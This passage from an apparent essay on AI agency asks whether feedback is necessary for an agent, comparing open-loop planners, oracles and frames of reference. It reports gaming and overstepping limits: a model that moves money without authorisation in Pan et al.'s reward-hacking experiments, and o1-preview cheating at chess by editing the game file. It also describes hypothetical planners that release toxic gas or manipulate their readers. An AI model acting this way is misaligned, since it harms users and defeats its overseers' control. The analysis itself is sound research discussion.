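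Lean could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody yet understands, because a proof only has to be valid. But whether a plan to cure cancer is good depends on what it would do to people, and no program can check that with similar certainty. Ngo suggested letting a planner output only a short, general description of its plan, which would leave less room for a trap. Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on how hard the plan was to find. A program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is perfectly safe but useless.

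### Oracles that do not model their own effects

A different proposal is to build an oracle that never predicts the effects of its answers. It would search its world model for a fixed number of steps and report its best guess. Such an oracle could not deliberately deceive anyone, because deliberate deception requires predicting how an answer will affect its reader. Nobody has yet shown how to build a powerful oracle of this kind.

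This design would remove one source of danger, a planner that chooses its words to manipulate its readers, but its plans could still be dangerous. If someone asked which actions would eliminate a disease fastest, the oracle could accurately describe a plan that would harm millions of people, without predicting that anyone would follow it.

To answer a hard question, the oracle might also have to choose what to look up, set itself smaller problems and divide its time. Such plans about its own thinking would be harmless if they stayed inside the computer, but researchers do not know how to guarantee that a powerful system would never extend them to the outside world, for example by seizing another computer to think faster.

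The open-loop planner cannot have this safety feature, because comparing plans requires it to predict what its own outputs will do. Although it lacks feedback, it has the ability that the oracle's designers want to leave out.

### Making plans and executing them

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applies the term "agentic planning" only to systems that both use a model of the world to form plans that serve their objectives and carry out those plans. This definition excludes thermostats. It also excludes a language model that merely continues a prompt for an excellent business plan, unless the model chooses its text to promote an objective of its own.

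Carlsmith allows a system that can only answer questions to count, so executing a plan can mean just giving an answer. The definition also does not require learning during use or a continuing series of actions. The overnight planner qualifies because it chooses a schedule by its predicted effects and then runs it.

Carlsmith's argument about threats to humanity concerns only those agentic planners that also outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. The overnight planner has neither property, but a much more capable blind planner could have both, because neither requires a sensor that operates while a plan is running.

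His reason for focusing on power-seeking does suggest that feedback matters, however. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to prevent people from cleaning it up. A system seeking power would actively work against people who tried to stop it. Once a blind plan is running, it is more like contamination, because it cannot respond to anything people do. The planner can only anticipate resistance beforehand, and people can respond in a way it did not predict, as an opponent at Go can.

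### Harm that comes from feedback

Experiments have also shown that feedback can itself cause harm. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) showed this for in-context reward hacking, in which a language model pursuing an objective during use causes harmful side effects, without any further training.

In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote Twitter posts to make them more engaging, using its earlier posts as a guide. Over the rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another, a model had to pay a bill using simulated banking tools. When it received an error message because the account did not have enough money, the model could respond by moving money from another account without permission. Pan and co-authors concluded that tests on fixed sets of questions miss such behaviour because the harm develops over several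 rounds.

Later models showed similar behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research told models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview often tried to cheat, for example by altering the file that recorded the position. This also qualifies Ngo's chess example, because chess is a safe task for a program that can only choose moves but may not be for one that can edit files.

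Feedback contributed to the harm in these cases in two ways. From it, the model learned that its first approach was failing, which gave it a reason to look for another, and learned which alternatives were available. A model that sent all its commands at once would have either paid the bill or failed to, without then trying another approach.

However, the experiments do not show that such harm requires feedback. Feedback let the language model discover that it could make the unauthorized transfer, but a blind planner whose model included the low balance and the second account could have planned the same transfer from the start.

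The lack of sensing can also be dangerous because the planner can't react when something goes wrong. If gas leaks, it continues its plan even if everyone nearby has collapsed, whereas a system that sensed the leak could shut a valve. Some harm also continues without further steering. A computer virus copies itself after its release, so a single fixed command could be enough to start an outbreak.

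### Dangerous plans, planners and executors

"Dangerous" has three meanings in this debate. A plan is dangerous if carrying it out would do serious harm. A planner is dangerous if its way of choosing tends to produce such plans. An executor, which carries out a plan, is dangerous if it has the means to do the harm.

Suppose a planner controls the valves of a chemical plant overnight, and its only target is to produce as much as possible by morning. It calculates that production will be highest if it releases a toxic by-product at 3 a.m., when no guard is there to intervene. It then sends the commands without sensing anything. The table compares this planner with other systems.

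| System | Dangerous plan | Dangerous planner | Dangerous executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a faulty sensor in a chemical plant | No plan | No | Yes |
| Timer that someone has mistakenly set to release the gas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Language model that imitates a harmful plan, which nobody follows | Yes | No | No |
| Oracle that recommends releasing the gas, which nobody does | Yes | Yes | No |
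| Blind planner that controls the valves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On that night, the timer does as much damage as the planner. But the planner can find a harmful method no person had thought of. It would also release the gas at another time if it learned beforehand that the guard's rounds had moved to 3 a.m.

A blind planner does not need to be dangerous to show that agency does not require feedback. The harmless overnight planner is just as good a counterexample for anyone who accepts that choosing and carrying out a plan makes a system an agent. Danger matters for the further objection that the feedback criterion overlooks systems people have good reason to fear.

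That objection needs a dangerous planner whose commands reach something able to do harm. A dangerous plan is not enough, because it may be only words on a page, and neither is a dangerous executor, because a time bomb is dangerous without planning anything. The executor can be as simple as a valve, and neither it nor the planner has to adjust to anything during the run. The blind planner at the chemical plant meets these conditions. An oracle whose plans people carry out is a weaker example, because those people can see what is happening and change course, so a supporter of feedback-based criteria can reply that the agent is the oracle and the people together.

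## Whether any planner is really outside a feedback loop

Defenders of the feedback criterion can argue that the open-loop planner is not a counterexample, because it is in a feedback loop once we look beyond the time when its plan is running. The loop might lie in the search that produced the plan, the training that produced the planner, whoever carries out the plan, or repeated use. Treating an oracle and the people who follow its plans as a single agent is one version of this defence.

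To test each suggestion on the same case, suppose a battery laboratory asks a language model for a twelve-week research plan to make its batteries last longer. The model has no tools, writes the whole plan in a single answer, and receives nothing from the laboratory while the staff carry it out.

### A loop inside the search

Many planners work by trial and correction. The program that steers a self-driving car may simulate a path, find that it passes too close to a van, adjust the path and simulate it again. The result of each simulation affects the next path, so the search is itself a feedback loop. It moves towards a good plan much as a thermostat brings a room towards its set point. The car also has a second loop, because it senses the traffic as it drives and starts new searches.

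In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. This definition seems to cover such a search but, as Kenton and colleagues note, it does not specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment.

The language model has its own loop while it writes, because each small piece of text it produces becomes part of what it reads before producing the next. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. If the model's own text counts as its environment, the model meets the wording of the feedback criterion.

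However, this loop receives no information from the laboratory, so it cannot correct for outside disturbances. If a supplier sends a contaminated chemical in week five, the model could not have discovered this by rereading its draft. A loop inside the search therefore lacks the main advantage of feedback, which is correcting for unforeseen events.

If internal loops counted as feedback, the criterion would also classify some ordinary arithmetic as agency. One way to calculate the square root of 2 is to start with a guess x and repeatedly replace it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. The error in each guess determines the next correction, but hardly anyone would call the calculation an agent. Some planners also have no such loop. The overnight planner scored three schedules and picked the best, and the score of one schedule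 had no effect on which it considered next.

### A loop in training or design

The language model may have learned to plan from past feedback. If laboratories had carried out its earlier plans and developers had trained it on the results, the feedback loop would have included the outside world. But experiments are slow, and developers can train a planning model without running any.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a method for training a language model to write research plans. Language models extract research goals and grading criteria from scientific papers. The model in training writes a plan for each goal, and a copy of the model from before training grades the plan using criteria that the model in training does not see. Nobody carries out the plans. Machine-learning experts still found that the training significantly improved the plans, though they judged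 only the plans and not any results.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method because a research plan has no answer that a program can verify. It takes each question from a paper's goal and background, and the grading criteria from the paper's method and experiments, so that a model cannot get a good grade by paraphrasing the question. The criteria therefore reflect real experiments that other people performed, but the model is trained without any results from carrying out its own plans.

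Training can also use some real results and leave out others. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good result can increase the credit given to much earlier steps. *MONA* (2025) instead rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. Suppose a step earns 1 point immediately and leads to another 10 later, but the overseer expects only 4. Ordinary training could credit the step with 11 points, but MONA credits it with 5. The feedback loop is closed only for immediate results, because the overseer's estimate replaces the later ones.

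Even if the battery planner had learned entirely from real experiments, past feedback would be a poor test of agency. A locksmith may make a key by trying it in the lock and filing it wherever it sticks. Feedback shaped the key, but the key is not an agent. The same is true of almost every object that somebody has tested and improved, including the heater's timer. A criterion that counted past feedback would therefore face the timer and the key as counterexamples, in addition to the thermostat.

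Kenton and colleagues avoid this result by counting the thermostat as an agent only together with its designer. A defender could likewise count the planner as an agent only together with its training. But then the agent would include a process that may have ended years before anyone asked for the battery plan.

### A loop through whoever carries out the plan

The laboratory's staff can see what happens and change the procedure if a battery overheats in week two. This is a feedback loop, but it does not include the language model unless someone tells the model what happened.

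Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models already acted on the world, for instance when people followed their plans or other software used their output, but mostly lacked a way to perceive the effects. Tools now often provide one, and a chemist could give the battery planner similar feedback by typing in each week's measurements and asking for a revised plan.

In that case, the model and the staff might together be an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as one agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Their main example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic adjusts its scores to match the rewards that follow. Together the two parts aim directly at the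 reward, although neither does so alone.

Similarly, the model might aim only to write plans that the chemist approves, while the model and the laboratory together pursue longer battery life. The agent is then in a closed loop, as the feedback criterion requires, but that agent is the larger system. It does not follow that the model is an agent, just as it does not follow that the critic by itself pursues the reward.

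Some planners have no larger system of this kind. At the chemical plant, for example, nobody is there to correct the blind planner's commands.

### A loop across repeated uses

Someone could still give the planner the result of its plan the next morning. Suppose the overnight planner's model has c = 1, but the room loses heat faster, and c is really 1.25. It is 0 degrees outside. On Monday night the planner orders 20 units of heat, and the room settles at 20/1.25 = 16 degrees. If someone enters that temperature on Tuesday morning, the planner can calculate that c is 20/16 = 1.25. On Tuesday night it orders 25 units, and the room settles at 20 degrees.

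The planner gets no feedback during the night, but the series of nights forms a closed loop. A defender of the feedback criterion could therefore call it an agent over the whole week. But whether it was an agent on Monday night would then depend on whether someone read a thermometer on Tuesday morning. The defender could answer that the planner only has to be able to use such a reading. That would avoid the odd result, but a planner that never receives a reading would then also count as an agent, so the criterion would no longer require an actual loop.

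The language model does not automatically learn from one use to the next. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which its effects could reach later training, from the loosest loop to the tightest:

- People publish the model's output on the internet, and developers include it in the training data for the next model.
- Developers use records of conversations to train later versions of the same model.
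- The model's outputs and users' responses update it continuously.

At the time, developers trained a new generation about once a year, so a result from the twelve-week battery project might well have arrived after the project was over. The loop would also run through a series of models, so Kulveit and colleagues require successive models to be similar enough to identify with one another.

Some plans are never repeated. A person who writes a will is clearly acting as an agent, but others carry out the plan and the writer never learns how it went. A defender of feedback-based criteria can point to feedback in the rest of the person's life, but a machine that makes one plan, runs it once and is then scrapped has no such history. It remains a counterexample unless the feedback loop in its search or training is enough to meet the criteria.

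### Agency relative to a frame

Whether the battery planner is in a feedback loop depends on what one includes in the system and how long one watches it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether any system is an agent similarly depends on the chosen reference frame, a set of commitments about how to apply the definition of agency.

They start from four conditions, based largely on the 2009 account by Barandiaran and co-authors: a boundary, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and outputs that adapt to inputs in pursuit of that goal. Each condition requires a further choice. Applied to the thermostat, the choices might look like this:

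| Condition | A frame that favours agency | A frame that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The thermometer and switch form one system | The thermostat is just a part of the house |
| Source of action | The switch's position causes the heating | The designer's rule causes the switch's position |
| Goal | Any target that helps to predict behaviour counts | Only a target that the system sets itself counts |
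| Adaptation | Any change in output counts | Only a change in the rule counts |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary between an agent and its surroundings with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues accept for their own method.

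Goals are harder, because one can describe any system that produces outputs as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that. And if we suppose that a system values every outcome equally, anything it does is optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour would differ in at least two situations, which excludes a heater that follows its timer whatever happens. But this criterion is also a choice about which goals to count.

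Whether either counterexample meets the adaptation condition depends on how the condition is applied. A thermostat adapts if switching the heating on in a cold room counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires changing its rule. The overnight planner does not adapt in either sense between 9 p.m. and morning, but it does adapt if the period considered includes the evening, when it chose a schedule to suit the forecast.

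In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) made a similar claim about the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer uses to describe a system. One of their guidelines is that an agent can change its state without a stimulus. Someone who records only when a heater switches on and off will see a thermostat do this. Once the record includes the room's temperature, each switch has an obvious stimulus.

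The argument from frames is a persuasive reason to say what one means before asking whether something is an agent, but a weaker reason to call the choice of frame arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues do. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed measured from a platform into one measured from a train. Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion and leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work. They also don't say how to choose a frame, though they mention Dennett's view that it is useful to treat some systems as agents. That view could become a rule for preferring frames that predict well.

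*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to definitions of agency that rely on an outside observer, because whether a system counts as an agent can then vary with what the observer assumes. It prefers an account in which the system determines its own actions through laws that apply to it as a whole. That account still has to establish which level of description picks out the whole.

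### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a system's goal is not an objective fact that researchers can measure. If they are right, the choice of frame matters more than it otherwise would. They examine one approach based on behaviour and another based on what happens inside the system.

The behavioural approach measures how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. In a measure proposed by Matt MacDermott and co-authors, a mouse that takes the one best route to some cheese scores highly, and a mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score. Rajcic and Søgaard consider a case with no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one that is just wandering.

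As with the flush toilet, it is also unclear how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A thermostat's goal could be a room at 20 degrees or a thermometer reading of 20, and the overnight planner's could be a room at 20 degrees or a prediction of 20, so feedback does not remove the ambiguity.

Another problem arises when two mice watch each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other chooses, so a model of their goals contains a cycle. The calculations soon become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

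The other approach looks for goals inside a system. To test it, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because such simple networks may not have goals at all and the method under criticism uses a network's activity while it runs, not its weights.

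The argument about behaviour is stronger, but it does not show that every description of a goal is equally good. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse follows it, the mouse's goal was not simply to go right. A measurement may depend on which goals the researcher thought to compare, but an experiment can still rule some of them out. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They recommend putting systems in realistic simulations and watching how their behaviour develops.

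### What different sciences count as an agent

Scientists in different fields already use different frames. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) illustrates this with a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food by spreading along every path, then withdrawing from the unsuccessful ones.

A control theorist can model the mould as a network of tubes, each with its own feedback loop:

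dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density of the mould in tube i, ρᵢ* is that tube's set point, which depends on nutrients, and the sum covers the neighbouring tubes. The first term works like a proportional thermostat, and the second evens out differences between neighbours. The control theorist considers this enough for minimal agency.

According to Hallgren, a cognitive scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent, because it has no memory or representation of a goal. A developmental biologist would see clear goal-directed behaviour spread across many cooperating regions of the cell, and a computer scientist would see an optimization process without a true agent. Researchers in these fields disagree partly about what "agent" means, but they also make different predictions. For example, the control theorist's model implies that the mould learns nothing from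 one maze to the next, while the biologist expects it to adapt to new kinds of challenge.

Hallgren also compares what six fields need in their models. All six require goal-directedness, but only four require feedback: developmental biology, AI and robotics, control theory, and cognitive science. In evolutionary theory, feedback is sufficient for some predictions but not necessary, and Hallgren gives no entry for it in behavioural economics. The comparison suggests that a scientist can study goal-directed behaviour without making feedback part of the definition. It does not show that scientists in those four fields endorse the feedback criterion, because it is illustrative and concerns what helps each field to predict behaviour.

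### Letting a purpose narrow the choice

The sciences chose their frames to suit what they wanted to predict, and the same approach can help with planners. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate harm. They deliberately avoided a yes-or-no definition and listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

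- **Underspecification:** the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far ahead.

None of these requires a system to sense the results of its actions. A thermostat acts directly and has an objective, but its rule specifies exactly what to do and it does not plan. The blind planner at the chemical plant works out its own method and controls the valves directly, so it has considerably more agency on this account.

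The battery planner also works out its own method, but people carry out its plan. A defender of the feedback criterion would say that these people complete the loop and so make an agent possible. Chan and colleagues would say that they reduce the model's agency, because they can refuse to carry out a harmful step. The views differ because the feedback criterion is about how a system corrects its errors, while Chan and colleagues are concerned with what might stop it from doing harm.

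The purpose of an analysis can also determine how long a period it should cover. The planner at the chemical plant releases the gas at 3 a.m. If someone reports the result at 7 a.m., the planner may choose differently the next night, so a person studying how it learns should include that report. The report comes four hours too late to help prevent the first release, so a person with that aim should leave it out.
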